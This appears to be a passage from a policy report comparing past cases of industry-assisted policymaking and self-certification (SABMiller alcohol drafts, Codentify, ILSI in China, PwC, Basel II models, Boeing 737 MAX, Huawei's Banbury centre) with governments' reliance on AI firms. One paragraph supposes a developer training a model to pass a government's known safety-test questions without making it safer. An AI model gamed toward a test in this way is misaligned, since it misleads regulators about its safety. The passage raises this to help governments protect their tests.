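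The IFC had reasons to favour the Lesotho hospital, even though it was not selling hospitals. It had presented the project as a model, and by 2014 it was discussing similar ones with Nigeria and Benin. Advisers on such deals also commonly earn part of their fee only when the parties sign, so an adviser who tells the government to reject the deal gives up money. Lesotho needed someone to ask what share of health spending the hospital would take, and which clinics would go without funding if patient numbers grew. A health ministry considering a national AI helpline needs someone to ask the same questions, and a supplier's engineers, however helpful, are unlikely to raise them.

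### How AI firms differ from donors

Much of the evidence on aid comes from poor countries with weak institutions. Britain and Singapore have their own experienced model testers, who can judge whether a method is useful or only looks impressive on paper, so they are less likely to end up with an institution that exists but doesn't do its job. The evidence applies much better to Rwanda, although its government is more capable than those of the fragile states where the IMF struggled.

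AI firms are also better placed than donors to learn whether anyone uses their help. A company that gives away API credits can see every request, while an aid agency has to send someone to find out whether officials open the new budget software. But the company will be tempted to report heavy use as success, as happened with the first figures from Rwanda's tutoring project.

Lessons about AI models go out of date faster than lessons in budgeting, so to find out whether training had lasted, an evaluator would have to test officials on a model they had never seen. A ministry could do this fairly easily and without the firm's permission. It could plant 20 faults in a practice version of its helpline and count how many its officials found before the course, just after it and two years later, with new faults each time. If they found 6, then 14, then 9, the course would have raised their score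 by 8 points, 3 of which remained two years later. The result would also depend on who had left and how hard the faults were, but the ministry would still know more about the lasting effect of its training than the IMF's evaluators could usually say about the IMF's.

Governments may soon have fewer alternatives to company help, which would give them less reason to be selective about it. Aid for development programmes, projects and technical co-operation fell by 26.3% in 2025, the largest drop on record, according to OECD figures reported by Third World Network.

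The evidence on aid is also of little use for judging an adviser whom the recipient regulates, because governments seldom regulate the donor agencies that advise them. Mozambique's donors had their own political and commercial interests, but its finance officials were not going to use their new skills to audit the donors. In contrast, officials in Singapore who learned from Anthropic how to evaluate AI models will use those skills to evaluate Anthropic's own model, Claude.

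## What happened when industries helped write the policies that governed them?

Brewers, cigarette makers, soft-drink companies and tax advisers have all helped governments with rules that affected their own businesses, so they are a closer comparison for AI developers than aid agencies are. In four cases, researchers or investigators obtained enough drafts, emails and company records to trace the effects of that help.

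### Alcohol policies in four African countries

Lesotho adopted its first national alcohol policy in October 2007. In its 2008 annual report, the brewer SABMiller listed the policy as a result of its work with African governments and said that five more countries' policies were nearly complete. SABMiller had helped run workshops where officials, charities and drinks companies discussed what a policy should contain, and one of its managers wrote up the proposals.

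Governments had good reasons to accept a finished draft. Drinking and the harm it causes were increasing, and their health services were short of qualified people. Malawi, for example, had 266 doctors for nearly 13 million people in 2004.

Bakke and Endal (2010), in *Alcohol policies out of context*, found that very little in these drafts was local. They got copies from people at non-governmental organisations who had taken part in the consultations. The file properties of both the Malawian and Lesotho drafts listed the author as "mramsay" and the company as SABMiller Africa Asia. An electronic comparison of the two texts, each more than 30 pages long, showed 108 differences, of which 47 were country names or other local details, 23 were small changes of wording, 12 were moved passages and only 26 affected the meaning. Botswana's draft was also very similar, while Uganda's shared many paragraphs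 but had a different structure.

Governments often copy good laws from each other, so the resemblance alone proves little, but the contents are more troubling. All four drafts reserved seats for the drinks industry on a national council that would carry out the policy and review it every four or five years. Three called self-regulation "the most suitable way to manage marketing and promotions". The drafts gave more prominence to education campaigns than to higher taxes and limits on where and when people can buy alcohol, which are among the measures best supported by evidence. They suggested reviewing the legal drink-driving limit and treating offenders but not random breath tests, and most of the measures they left out would probably have reduced beer sales.

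The drafts also fitted the countries badly. The goal of Malawi's draft was to move "all Malawians to safer drinking patterns", although a survey had found that 77% of them didn't drink. It promised treatment services in towns and villages, which the country's 266 doctors would have struggled to provide.

Mitch Ramsay, the SABMiller manager, replied that workshop participants had invited him to record their proposals. He said they had discussed measures for the whole population and research sponsored by the World Health Organization (WHO). Little of that discussion appeared in the text. The other facilitator, Keith Evans, worked for South Australia's health department and was also a consultant to a policy centre that the big drinks companies fund. Evans said he had acted independently, at the governments' request, and had told each workshop that he represented neither Australia nor the industry.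 But SABMiller had enabled him to attend, and two of the drafts included thanks to a "Consultant and facilitator from Government of South Australia".

Bakke and Endal have much more evidence about the drafts than about what happened in the workshops, and they didn't measure any effect on health. The only loss to the governments that anyone can document is that they didn't seriously consider the measures most likely to work.

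*Harmful Use of Alcohol*, a later review, reports that Malawi's policy took more than seven extra years to come into force and gives this as an example of the industry blocking rules it disliked. The review also says that after Bakke and Endal published their analysis, the companies turned to public relations, lobbying and charitable sponsorship. According to *Corporate social responsibility, policy framing and strategic marketing*, Uganda approved a policy in June 2019 that called for strong regulation of alcohol's price, marketing and availability, but government leadership has since been largely absent.

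### Codentify, the cigarette makers' tracking system

A cigarette company gets paid when it sells to a distributor, even if the distributor then smuggles the cigarettes into a country with higher taxes. In the 1990s, by one estimate, a third of the world's cigarette exports ended up on the illicit market. The European Union sued several companies over smuggling in 2000. It dropped its case against Philip Morris International (PMI) in 2004, in return for $1.25 billion over 12 years and other commitments. Under this and later settlements, the big cigarette companies had to mark their products with codes that investigators could trace.

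Philip Morris International patented Codentify, a system that prints a 12-character code on each cigarette pack as it leaves the production line. In 2010 it licensed Codentify free to its three main competitors, and together they promoted it to governments. The offer was tempting because governments were losing tax to smugglers, the technology already existed, and nobody knew the supply chain better than the companies. The main alternative was a tax stamp from an outside supplier, which combines a code with hard-to-forge physical features such as holograms.

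Article 5.3 of the WHO's tobacco treaty, which took effect in 2005, requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial interests. Guidelines from 2008 describe the conflict between the industry and public health as irreconcilable. They advise governments to meet the industry only when regulation requires it, to do so openly, and to refuse partnerships, non-binding agreements and help with drafting laws. In 2012 the treaty's members adopted a protocol on smuggling, under which tracking "shall not be performed by or delegated to the tobacco industry".

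Gilmore, Gallagher and Rowell (2018) report in *Tobacco industry's elaborate attempts to control a global track and trace system* that the tobacco companies responded by making Codentify look independent. Their evidence includes leaked company documents, a whistleblower's legal papers, and patent and trademark registers. The companies' agreement called for an "independent reputable organization" to run the system for each government. In 2011 the companies founded an association to promote Codentify, and its brochure didn't mention that the industry had developed and patented the product.

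In 2012 Kenya invited bids for a tracking system. British American Tobacco (BAT) helped a Danish firm, FractureCode, rather than bidding openly itself. BAT obtained the tender documents for the firm, found a consultant to represent it, and drafted a letter of protest for it to send. The Danish embassy lobbied the Kenyan tax authority on FractureCode's behalf and charged the firm for nine hours' work. The embassy may not have known about BAT's involvement.

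Kenya chose SICPA, a leading supplier of tax stamps. According to government figures, legal sales of cigarettes and cigars rose by 49% and tobacco tax revenue by 20% between 2013 and 2015. Other changes in enforcement or taxation may account for part of this, and SICPA, like the tobacco companies, had a commercial interest. But Gilmore and colleagues report no comparable success for Codentify. The industry said the system was in use in more than 100 countries, yet the tobacco companies' own brands still made up roughly 60 to 70% of the illicit market. Codentify may have worked badly, or the companies' control may have made it useless. This isn't proof that the companies were smuggling, because other people can divert genuine cigarettes.

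Luk Joossens and Anna Gilmore had called Codentify inadequate in an earlier study. *Assessment of the European Union's illicit trade agreements* (Joossens, Gilmore and colleagues, 2016) explains that it fails the protocol's requirement that governments control the tracking system. The European Commission's own assessment of the PMI agreement, from the same year, was more favourable. It found that seizures of genuine PMI cigarettes had fallen by about 85% between 2006 and 2014, but that the illicit market as a whole had not shrunk because other brands had replaced PMI's. The agreement expired in July 2016, after the EU had legislated for its own tracking system.

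The month before, the companies' association had announced the sale of Codentify to a new firm, Inexto, reportedly for one Swiss franc. Inexto's managing director had spent 14 years in charge of product tracking at PMI. A PMI spokesperson said that Codentify now complied with the treaty. That November the treaty's members urged governments not to consider any tobacco industry proposals or assistance on tracking. Gilmore and colleagues go further, advising officials to assume that the industry is still involved in any system based on Codentify, because few ministries have time to search trademark registers.

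### Obesity policy in China

The help China received came from the International Life Sciences Institute (ILSI), a nonprofit that gets most of its money from companies. A Coca-Cola vice-president founded it in 1978 to bring together scientists from industry, government and universities. Chen Chunming, a well-connected nutritionist who had led China's national academy of preventive medicine, started its Chinese branch in 1993.

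The branch offered conferences, foreign experts and draft policies when the government had little money for chronic disease and little interest in it. By 2003 the branch had proposed the weight thresholds that define obesity in Chinese adults and written prevention guidelines, which the health ministry issued in its own name. Chen later said the branch had drafted the guidelines and asked the ministry to request them.

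Susan Greenhalgh, a Harvard anthropologist, suspected that Coca-Cola had used the branch to shift attention from sugary drinks to exercise. For *The soda industry and anti-obesity policy* (2019), she interviewed 25 people in Beijing in late 2013, mainly obesity specialists. She also sorted the 72 items about obesity in the branch's newsletters from 1999 to 2015 by what each event emphasised. In the first five years, five of 12 items were about diet and none was mainly about exercise. From 2010 to 2015, 60% were about exercise and 23% about diet.

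With only twelve items, one more event would move a share by about eight percentage points, but a rise from zero to 60% is too large to explain that way. Part of the shift followed a 2004 WHO strategy that gave diet and exercise equal weight. The figures also cover only the activities of ILSI's branch, and it was the ministry that decided what became policy. Greenhalgh notes that health targets on nutrition were mostly limited to salt, and that China had neither a tax on sugary drinks nor restrictions on advertising food to children. She accepts that nobody can measure the company's effect on policy precisely, and ministry officials didn't respond to her.

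Her account of how the influence worked is persuasive partly because it doesn't depend on anyone having lied. Most of the foreign speakers at the branch's six international conferences on exercise had ties to ILSI or Coca-Cola. At one of them, in 2013, Coca-Cola's chief science officer said of the research, "It's not our science, it's theirs." That may have been true, but the company had chosen to fund scientists who already put exercise first. Chinese researchers in the audience could easily have taken those scientists' view for the American consensus.

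ILSI's *Setting the Record Straight* (2019) answered that Chinese policy had always combined diet with exercise, and that at least three companies must fund every ILSI project so that none dominates. It also said that ILSI makes no policy recommendations, but it credits the Chinese branch with "technical support and recommendations" for the ministry's guidelines.

Greenhalgh replied in *The Controversy Over ILSI's Role in China Heats Up* that she had never accused China of ignoring diet. She also pointed to a fellowship programme in exercise science whose only corporate funder was Coca-Cola. At her request, ILSI corrected two misstatements of her argument.

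China also benefited. Greenhalgh credits the branch with getting obesity onto the national agenda, and by ILSI's count its school exercise programme had reached nearly 2,400 schools by 2018. Exercise is good for children regardless of who funds it. China's 2016 dietary guidelines supported limiting sugary drinks, so the company's influence had limits.

Publicity changed Coca-Cola's behaviour more than any new rule did. In 2015 the New York Times revealed that the company had funded a network of scientists who blamed obesity on inactivity. The people the newspaper named stopped appearing in the Chinese newsletters, and Coca-Cola began listing its research grants online. The company later said it no longer provided most of the funding for scientific studies, according to Harvard University's *Harvard research reveals Coke's fingerprints on health policy in China* (2019). In an editorial in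 the medical journal BMJ, McKee (2019) argued that disclosure isn't enough, because reviewers who know about the funding may still underestimate the bias.

### PwC and Australia's tax law

In 2013 Australia's Treasury wanted advice on how to stop multinationals from avoiding tax. The people who know most about tax avoidance advise those companies, and one of them was Peter Collins, a partner at the accounting and consulting firm PwC. That December he signed a confidentiality agreement and joined the Treasury's consultations on new laws.

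He shared what he learned with colleagues, who used it to find clients. The Australian Senate committee's first report, *PwC* (2023), found that PwC earned at least A$2.5 million from the first round of this work and put A$180 million a year in tax at risk.

The emails leave little doubt about what some partners knew. On 5 August 2015 Collins confirmed to two internal mailing lists that the main law would start on 1 January. That day another partner, Paul McNab, told a multinational that a January start "remains likely". In September Collins described a meeting to a colleague and added that it was "all supposed to be secret". In January 2016 McNab told Tom Seymour, who then led PwC's tax practice, that the accuracy of Collins's "intelligence" had helped a great deal, and Seymour congratulated the team. These details come from the Australian Senate's second report on PwC, from 2024, which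 drew on the firm's own account.

PwC stressed that nobody had told the clients the start date was confidential. It also said that many of the 63 people who received at least one of the emails had done nothing wrong.

The breach took years to become public. The tax office noticed in April 2016 that companies were working around the new law, and it demanded documents from the big accounting firms. PwC responded with thousands of legal privilege claims. By the end of 2017 the tax office had found hints that Collins had broken his promise, but under secrecy laws it could give the Treasury only a general warning. In February 2018 Collins signed another confidentiality agreement with the Treasury. The public found out in January 2023, after the regulator of tax agents had penalised him and the firm. That May a Senate committee published 144 pages of emails.

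The damage came from what Collins learned in the consultations. Neither Senate report says that Collins's advice made the law worse. The law took effect on the planned date, and the tax office spotted the avoidance schemes within months. However, the secretary of the tax agents' regulator told senators that PwC also seemed to want to influence the international tax reforms then under way.

The regulator cancelled Collins's registration and barred him from reapplying for two years. It ordered PwC to train its staff on conflicts of interest and to track those conflicts better. Seymour, by then chief executive, stood down, other partners left, and the police opened an investigation. PwC promised to separate its government work from the rest of the firm. The Parliament of Australia's *List of recommendations*, from the inquiry's final report, called for regular publication of consultancy contracts,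 along with any conflicts of interest that had arisen.

Three years later Australia had a similar scandal, this time involving a private client's secrets. Claims Journal's *PMG Australia Scandal Widens After It Confirms Optus Data Was Also Misused* (2026) reports that KPMG staff had passed sensitive information about the telecoms company Optus to colleagues who were bidding to audit its rival Telstra. The Business Times' *KPMG Australia spars with lawmakers amid probe into scandal* (2026) says the repeated scandals have raised questions about why the government hasn't passed tighter laws. Australia's agreement with Anthropic, signed the same year, has no clause on organisational conflicts of interest.

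### Which kinds of help went wrong

Companies with a stake in a policy didn't always spoil it. The drinks industry was also involved when Kenya wrote its alcohol policy, and Bakke and Endal found that Kenya's text reflected the independent evidence much better than the four they compared. In Uganda, one of those four, parliament had started the work, the health ministry was in charge, and the companies joined later. Uganda's draft was the least like the others.

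The worst results came where the industry, or a body it funded, wrote the first draft. A ministry that starts from someone else's text tends to argue about what is in it, but what the brewers had left out mattered more. This feature may deserve the most weight, but the evidence comes from only two countries, Kenya and Uganda. A ministry that can write its own policy is probably also better at spotting bad advice, so who wrote the draft may not fully explain the results.

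It also hurt when officials heard only one side. At the two African workshops that listed their participants, about 40% came from industry and fewer than 20% from non-governmental organisations. The Chinese conferences also had few speakers with other views. Kenya's tax authority, by contrast, had both SICPA and FractureCode to choose from. Competitors aren't neutral, but they have good reason to point out the faults in each other's products.

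All four cases involved some form of concealment. Officials in Nairobi couldn't allow for BAT's interest if they thought they were dealing with an unconnected Danish firm. Disclosure of an adviser's employer would have helped them more than it would have helped officials in Canberra, who already knew that Collins worked for PwC but couldn't see what he did after the meetings.

The tobacco rules are by far the strictest, and most were in place before the companies promoted Codentify together. The rules didn't stop the campaign, but they made it harder. The companies had to work through associations and partner firms, and BAT's own documents record that South Africa's health department wouldn't support an "industry" solution. In alcohol, a WHO expert committee recommended in 2007 that WHO not work with the industry on policy, but the recommendation didn't bind national governments. Coca-Cola's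 grant list was voluntary, and PwC's penalties came under an existing professional code.

### Are AI firms like these companies?

Cigarettes kill many of the people who use them as intended, so a tobacco policy that works will shrink the industry. Alcohol and sugary drinks are less extreme cases, but the most effective measures against their harms also reduce sales. But most uses of AI harm nobody, and a developer may sell more of a model that gives patients better advice. Under a ban on company help like the one in the tobacco guidelines, governments would lose early access to models, accident reports and much else that they can't easily get elsewhere. The ban would also rule out most of the agreements that Britain and Singapore have signed.

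The comparison with alcohol is closer where safety and sales conflict. Suppose the health ministry asked its supplier to draft a national policy on medical chatbots. The supplier might honestly recommend staff training, a voluntary code, labels telling patients they are talking to a machine, and an industry seat on the review board. These could all be useful, as education about drinking can be. But the ministry should also consider measures that would cost the supplier money, such as a limit on what a chatbot may be asked to do, compensation for injured patients, or a rule that a nurse must answer certain calls. If the draft includes no such measures, someone other than the supplier should review it before the minister does.

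PwC may be the best comparison, because tax advice is a legitimate service and governments need people who understand it. An AI developer could misuse a confidential consultation in a similar way. If officials told it which 200 questions they planned to use in a safety test, its engineers could train the next model to answer those questions well without making it safer. Nobody has shown that an AI firm has done this with a government's test. The ministry could reduce the temptation by discussing its methods with the firm but not the questions. If the ministry had to share some details, it could record who received them and bar those people from working on the firm's bid.

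AI firms also differ from each other more than cigarette companies do. Several have published embarrassing findings about their own models, which is not how BAT or PwC behaved. That is a reason to expect better of them, but sincerity may not be enough, since some of Coca-Cola's scientists were sincere too.

### The cases nobody hears about

These four cases are well known because something went wrong, so they can't show how often such help does harm. Suppose governments accept industry help 1,000 times and it does serious damage 100 of those times. If half of the harmful cases become public, but only 1% of the harmless ones do, people will hear about 50 harmful cases and nine harmless ones. They will think about 85% of such help goes wrong, when the true figure is 10%.

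The known cases could also understate how often harm occurred. The public didn't learn what Collins had done for more than seven years, and the emails came out only because a tax regulator gave them to senators. The African drafts came to light because someone passed them on. If most harmful cases stay hidden, the real number could be much larger.

The way researchers look for cases adds to the problem. The alcohol study was the first in a series on vested interests commissioned by the journal *Addiction*. In *Vested interests, addiction research and public policy*, the journal's editors, Babor, Miller and Edwards (2010), explain the series and invite readers with a story to tell, and documents to support it, to get in touch. This is a good way to find wrongdoing, but it gave readers no reason to report cases where a brewer had given a ministry sound advice. Research on poorer countries is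 also thin, especially on how companies take part while officials are still drafting a policy, according to *Alcohol industry involvement in the delayed South Africa Draft Liquor Amendment Bill*.

A fairer estimate would start with a complete list of agreements and follow every one, whether or not anybody complained. SABMiller's annual report has a partial list, which includes Swaziland, Zambia and Ghana as well as the countries whose drafts Bakke and Endal compared. The policies of those three might have been the same text with the country's name changed, or one of them might have looked more like Kenya's.

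## What happened when regulators relied on firms' own safety evidence?

The evidence from banking covers a more complete set of cases than the evidence from alcohol or tobacco policy. German records include both repaid and failed loans to companies, so researchers could check the ordinary risk estimates that banks had given their supervisors.

Regulators depend on estimates like these because they usually can't produce their own. To check a new airliner without its manufacturer's help, an aviation authority would need simulators, test pilots and many engineers, who would still know the design less well than the manufacturer's own engineers. In American aviation, the manufacturer therefore has to show that an aircraft meets the standards, and the regulator has to confirm that it does. A regulator short of staff will be tempted to let the company do some of the confirming as well.

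Bank supervisors relied on firms' own evidence when they let banks measure their own risk. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did the same when it let Boeing employees approve parts of Boeing's aircraft. Britain let Huawei pay for the examination of its telecoms equipment, but put a government official in charge of the verdict.

### Banks' own risk models

A bank's *capital* is roughly its shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Under the first Basel accord, the international standard of 1988, a bank needed €8 million of capital for every €100 million it lent to companies, however risky those companies were. That gave banks a reason to prefer riskier borrowers, who pay more interest. The Basel II rules of 2004 were meant to fix this by requiring more capital for riskier loans. A bank could use its own model to estimate how likely its borrowers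 were to default, once its supervisor had approved the model.

Suppose a bank lends €100 million to companies and estimates that 1% of them will default within a year. If the loans run for two and a half years and the bank loses 45% of what a defaulter owes, the Basel II formula requires about €7.4 million of capital. If the bank instead estimates a default rate of 0.5% for the same borrowers, the requirement falls to about €5.6 million, and the bank can lend about €133 million on the original €7.4 million.

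*The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) examined what banks did with this freedom, using data on individual German loans. German banks adopted the models in stages, so the researchers could compare loans made under the models with loans still under the fixed rules. They found that banks systematically underreported risk. In the working-paper version, actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than the models predicted, so if a model predicted that 1% of borrowers would default, between 1.5% and 2% did.

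Loans made under the models also defaulted more often and lost more money than loans under the fixed rules, yet the banks held less capital against them. Basel II was supposed to make banks hold more capital against riskier loans.

Behn and colleagues found that the banks with the most to gain from underreporting risk did more of it. An unexpected recession can push defaults above forecasts, but bad luck wouldn't explain that pattern. The banks also charged higher interest on the model-based loans, so the people setting prices seem to have noticed risk that the regulatory models didn't capture. Banks could underreport risk without inventing numbers, because modellers have to decide which years of data to use and which old defaults were freak events, and a bank can reward the choices that lower its capital requirement.

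A supervisor looking at only one bank would struggle to catch the problem. If a model predicts a 0.5% default rate on 200 loans, the supervisor should expect one default. Two would be twice the forecast, but two or more would occur about a quarter of the time even if the model were accurate. With 10,000 loans from many banks, 100 defaults where the models predicted 50 would be much harder to explain by chance, though defaults cluster in bad years. The study's data came from the German central bank's credit register, so the authorities already had much of the evidence they needed, though it still had to be combined.

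Large banks gained from the reform at the expense of smaller ones. Building a model and getting it approved is expensive, so small banks mostly stayed with the fixed rules and had to hold more capital than large banks did against similar loans.

#### Later limits on the models

In 2017 the Basel Committee, which writes the international rules, stopped banks from using their own models for some assets, including shares. It also set a floor, which countries are phasing in. A bank's total risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital it must hold, can't fall below 72.5% of what the standard method would give. If the bank in the example made no other loans and would need €8 million under the standard method, it would have to hold at least €5.8 million. Halving its estimate of defaults would still reduce that requirement by €1.6 million, compared with €1.8 million without the floor. The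 floor mainly restrains banks that cut their estimates by much more than half.

A brief on the German study, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that more complexity was unlikely to make banks safer and that simpler, more transparent rules would work better. Simple rules are harder to manipulate with a model, but banks responded to the very simple 1988 rule by choosing riskier borrowers. A floor under the models is a compromise between simple rules and models, but supervisors still have to judge whether a bank's estimate is honest.

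### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

For more than 50 years, the FAA has let company employees do some of its work. Until the 2000s it appointed individual engineers, each with a contact at the agency. Under a programme created in 2005, it authorises whole companies, and experienced ones like Boeing could choose the employees who would act for the FAA. Boeing still paid and supervised these employees. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes their work on the 737 MAX, which crashed twice, killing 346 people.

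The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down automatically. It relied on one of two sensors that measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the air. On a Lion Air flight from Jakarta in October 2018, the sensor gave false readings and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the pilots lost control. The same thing happened to an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019.

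#### What the FAA handed over

In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the MAX to Boeing, about a third. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%. The programme was supposed to leave new and safety-critical designs to the FAA. The agency kept the safety documents on MCAS at first, but then passed them to Boeing too.

About 45 people in the FAA's Boeing office oversaw about 1,500 designees. The office had only 24 engineers, six of them senior, and they had to certify aircraft as well as supervise the designees.

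#### What the FAA didn't hear

Boeing expected pilots to recognise an MCAS failure and correct it quickly. It therefore did not classify the software as safety-critical, and the lower rating meant less demanding safety assessments, according to Insurance Journal (2020). Like a bank supplying the default rate for its own model, Boeing supplied a figure for pilot reaction time that helped decide how strictly the regulator would treat it.

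Boeing had evidence that its assumption about pilots' response times was wrong. In 2012, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation in a simulator, compared with the four seconds assumed in federal guidance, and judged the result "catastrophic". At least four designees knew about the test. They were not required to tell the FAA, and the House committee found no evidence that any of them did.

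Other warnings raised inside Boeing also never reached the FAA. In 2013 Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". A designee agreed to the plan. In 2015 a designee asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and in 2016 one raised concerns about what would happen if it activated repeatedly. Boeing didn't properly address these concerns, which were about the two faults that brought the aircraft down.

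In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a more powerful MCAS that would also work at low speeds. Within hours, the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The official who approved the removal didn't know about the redesign. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

The FAA was partly responsible for how little it knew about MCAS. Insurance Journal reports that the FAA's flight-test staff knew MCAS had a wider range, but Boeing had not pointed out the revisions to the agency's certification engineers. Gates (2021) explains in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* that the FAA did not concentrate on MCAS because it depended on the manufacturer to say which changes were significant. The agency did not do its own detailed analysis of the system until January 2019,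 more than two months after the Lion Air crash. According to The Columbian, several FAA engineers said this was the first time anyone had shown them the full picture.

#### Why the designees kept quiet

In most cases, the designees broke no rule by staying silent. Some had tried to get Boeing to act, but their position made it hard to do more. In a Boeing survey from November 2016, 39% of the designees who answered said they had felt "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing managers also stood between the designees and the FAA's specialists, partly because the FAA had wanted fewer enquiries.

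Even a designee who reached the FAA with a concern might not have changed the outcome. The committee documented cases in which FAA specialists judged a Boeing design unsafe but their managers sided with the company, including disputes over the rudder cables on the MAX and lightning protection on the 787.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure called this regulatory capture. Its Democratic staff wrote the report, so readers may discount the label, but the staff drew on emails, interviews and an estimated 600,000 pages of records. The Department of Transportation's inspector general was more restrained in 2021, finding that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process but that the process didn't ensure that designees were independent enough. This conclusion is arguably more worrying, because an agency can punish a company for breaking the rules but has to rewrite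 them if an unsafe aircraft complies.

#### The case for delegation

In May 2019, the FAA's acting administrator, Dan Elwell, defended the agency's record by pointing out that American airlines had operated 90 million flights in ten years with one passenger death. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, gives a worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights. At that rate, 90 million flights would have included 30 to 36 fatal crashes.

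However, airlines elsewhere fly the same Boeings and Airbuses, so the difference between the American record and the world's has more to do with pilots, maintenance and air traffic control than with who approved the design. The American figures also leave out both MAX crashes, because foreign airlines operated the flights. The low worldwide rate is better evidence for delegation, since most of the aircraft were approved by authorities that delegate.

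That evidence supports delegation in general, which aviation authorities practise around the world, but it doesn't show that 87% was a safe share to delegate for the MAX. Crashes are so rare that a regulator could delegate too much for years before the statistics got worse. The Joint Authorities Technical Review took no position on whether delegation was desirable, but it warned that as aircraft become more complex, complying with every rule doesn't necessarily make them safe.

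#### What the 2020 law changed

Congress kept the basic system of delegation when it passed the *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act* in December 2020. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Year-End Funding Bill Creates New Requirements for Aircraft Certification* describes the changes as ways to strengthen that system.

The law addresses several of the failures on the MAX. It covers the disclosure of safety-critical information to the FAA and limits what the agency may delegate. The FAA must check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates findings that depend on them, and since January 2022 it has had to approve each new designee itself. AVweb's *Congress Passes “Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act”* reports that the FAA's own safety advisers now communicate with designees during certification.

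The law now bars companies from putting undue pressure on their designees. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*, Congress also repealed two provisions from 2018 that had told the FAA to certify aircraft faster, in part by making full use of delegation. Congress had therefore been directing the FAA to rely more on the practice that went wrong.

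The relationship between Boeing and the FAA was harder to change than the law. While the FAA was deciding whether the MAX could fly again, it ran simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, and the Senate Commerce Committee reported that Boeing had inappropriately influenced them. The inspector general made 14 recommendations in 2021, and by mid-2026 two were still open, including one to update the rule on adding new technology to old aircraft designs.

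### Huawei's examiners in Britain

Huawei opened its evaluation centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an agreement with the British government. The government wanted to manage the risk of using a Chinese company's equipment in the country's telecoms networks. Huawei's British subsidiary owned and paid for the centre. The centre's staff looked for weaknesses in the products that British operators used or planned to use.

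The government had put protections in place at the centre against this conflict of interest, which looks worse than Boeing's. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* describes how the protections worked.

Huawei paid the centre's staff, who numbered 38 by the end of 2018, but they couldn't keep their jobs without government security clearance. It was the same clearance that Britain requires of its intelligence officers, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, sponsored it. New recruits worked under escort until their clearance came through, which typically took six months. One failed to get it and had to leave.

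The centre's staff also had access to Huawei's source code, the instructions its programmers had written, and Huawei's headquarters accredited the centre's new building to hold all of it. The staff completed 39 product evaluations in 2018 and, on average, met the NCSC's target of examining every relevant product at least once every two years.

From 2014 a board chaired by Ciaran Martin oversaw the centre. Martin was in charge of cyber security at GCHQ and later also headed the NCSC. His deputy on the board was a senior Huawei executive, and the other members came from the government and the telecoms industry. Each year the board commissioned an audit of whether the centre could operate independently of Huawei's headquarters. In the 2018 audit the accounting firm Ernst & Young found no major concerns and one minor one, about how promptly information and equipment arrived.

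#### From reassurance to limited assurance

In 2016 the HCSEC Oversight Board told the government that the centre had given assurance that any risks from Huawei's equipment were "sufficiently mitigated". In 2018 the board said it could give "only limited assurance" of this, because the examiners had found problems in Huawei's engineering processes.

The 2019 report was harsher. The examiners had found further significant defects, and Huawei had made "no material progress" on the earlier ones. The board judged the company's plans to fix the defects inadequate and said it had seen nothing to give it confidence that Huawei could carry out the changes it had proposed. Every board member agreed to the report, including Huawei's executive. There was no confidential annex, so the public could read the full assessment.

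The board was also fair to Huawei. Li and Soo reported in the South China Morning Post that the board had ruled out Chinese state interference as the cause of the defects, a finding it would probably not have volunteered if it wanted a political excuse to ban the company.

So a body that a company pays for can report against the company's interest, but it is less clear that the system protected Britain's networks. Bad engineering habits rarely appear overnight, so Huawei probably had some of them in 2016, when the board was still reassuring ministers. The examiners may have become better at finding them, but finding them didn't get them fixed. The assurance was still limited in 2020, even though the centre had become more capable and passed another audit, according to Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report*.

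The board could only advise. In July 2020 the government announced that operators would have to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. Its main reason was that new American sanctions would force the company to change its chips, which would make future equipment harder to assess. The board's reports had given ministers good grounds for caution for two years, but ministers acted only in response to the sanctions.

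### What separated useful reliance from failure

| | German banks | Boeing 737 MAX | Huawei in Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw evidence | In the central bank's register, spread across many banks | Mostly inside Boeing | Source code at the centre |
| Public staff who could challenge it | Supervisors who approved the models | About 45 people for 1,500 designees | The NCSC's specialists |
| Who told the public | Researchers, years later | Investigators, after the crashes | The oversight board, every year |
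| Power to act | Supervisors could reject a model | The FAA could refuse to certify the aircraft | The board could advise ministers |

Who paid the examiners mattered less than who controlled them, since Boeing and Huawei both paid theirs. Boeing chose its designees and controlled their contact with the FAA. In Banbury, the government decided who was fit to examine Huawei's products, and its own official signed the findings. A regulator that can't afford to pay examiners can still insist on approving them and having its own official sign their findings.

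The FAA had by far the greatest power, because Boeing couldn't sell the MAX without its approval. It didn't use that power against MCAS because too few of its staff understood the system. The Huawei board knew a great deal about the equipment but couldn't order anyone to repair it. Regulators need both expertise and legal power, and a government setting up an AI testing body may find it easier to legislate for the power than to hire the experts.

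Raw evidence was also of little use by itself. The German authorities had the loan records, but researchers found the underreporting only when they matched predictions to defaults across many banks. An AI safety institute with complete test logs from five developers could likewise miss a pattern if it read each developer's logs separately.

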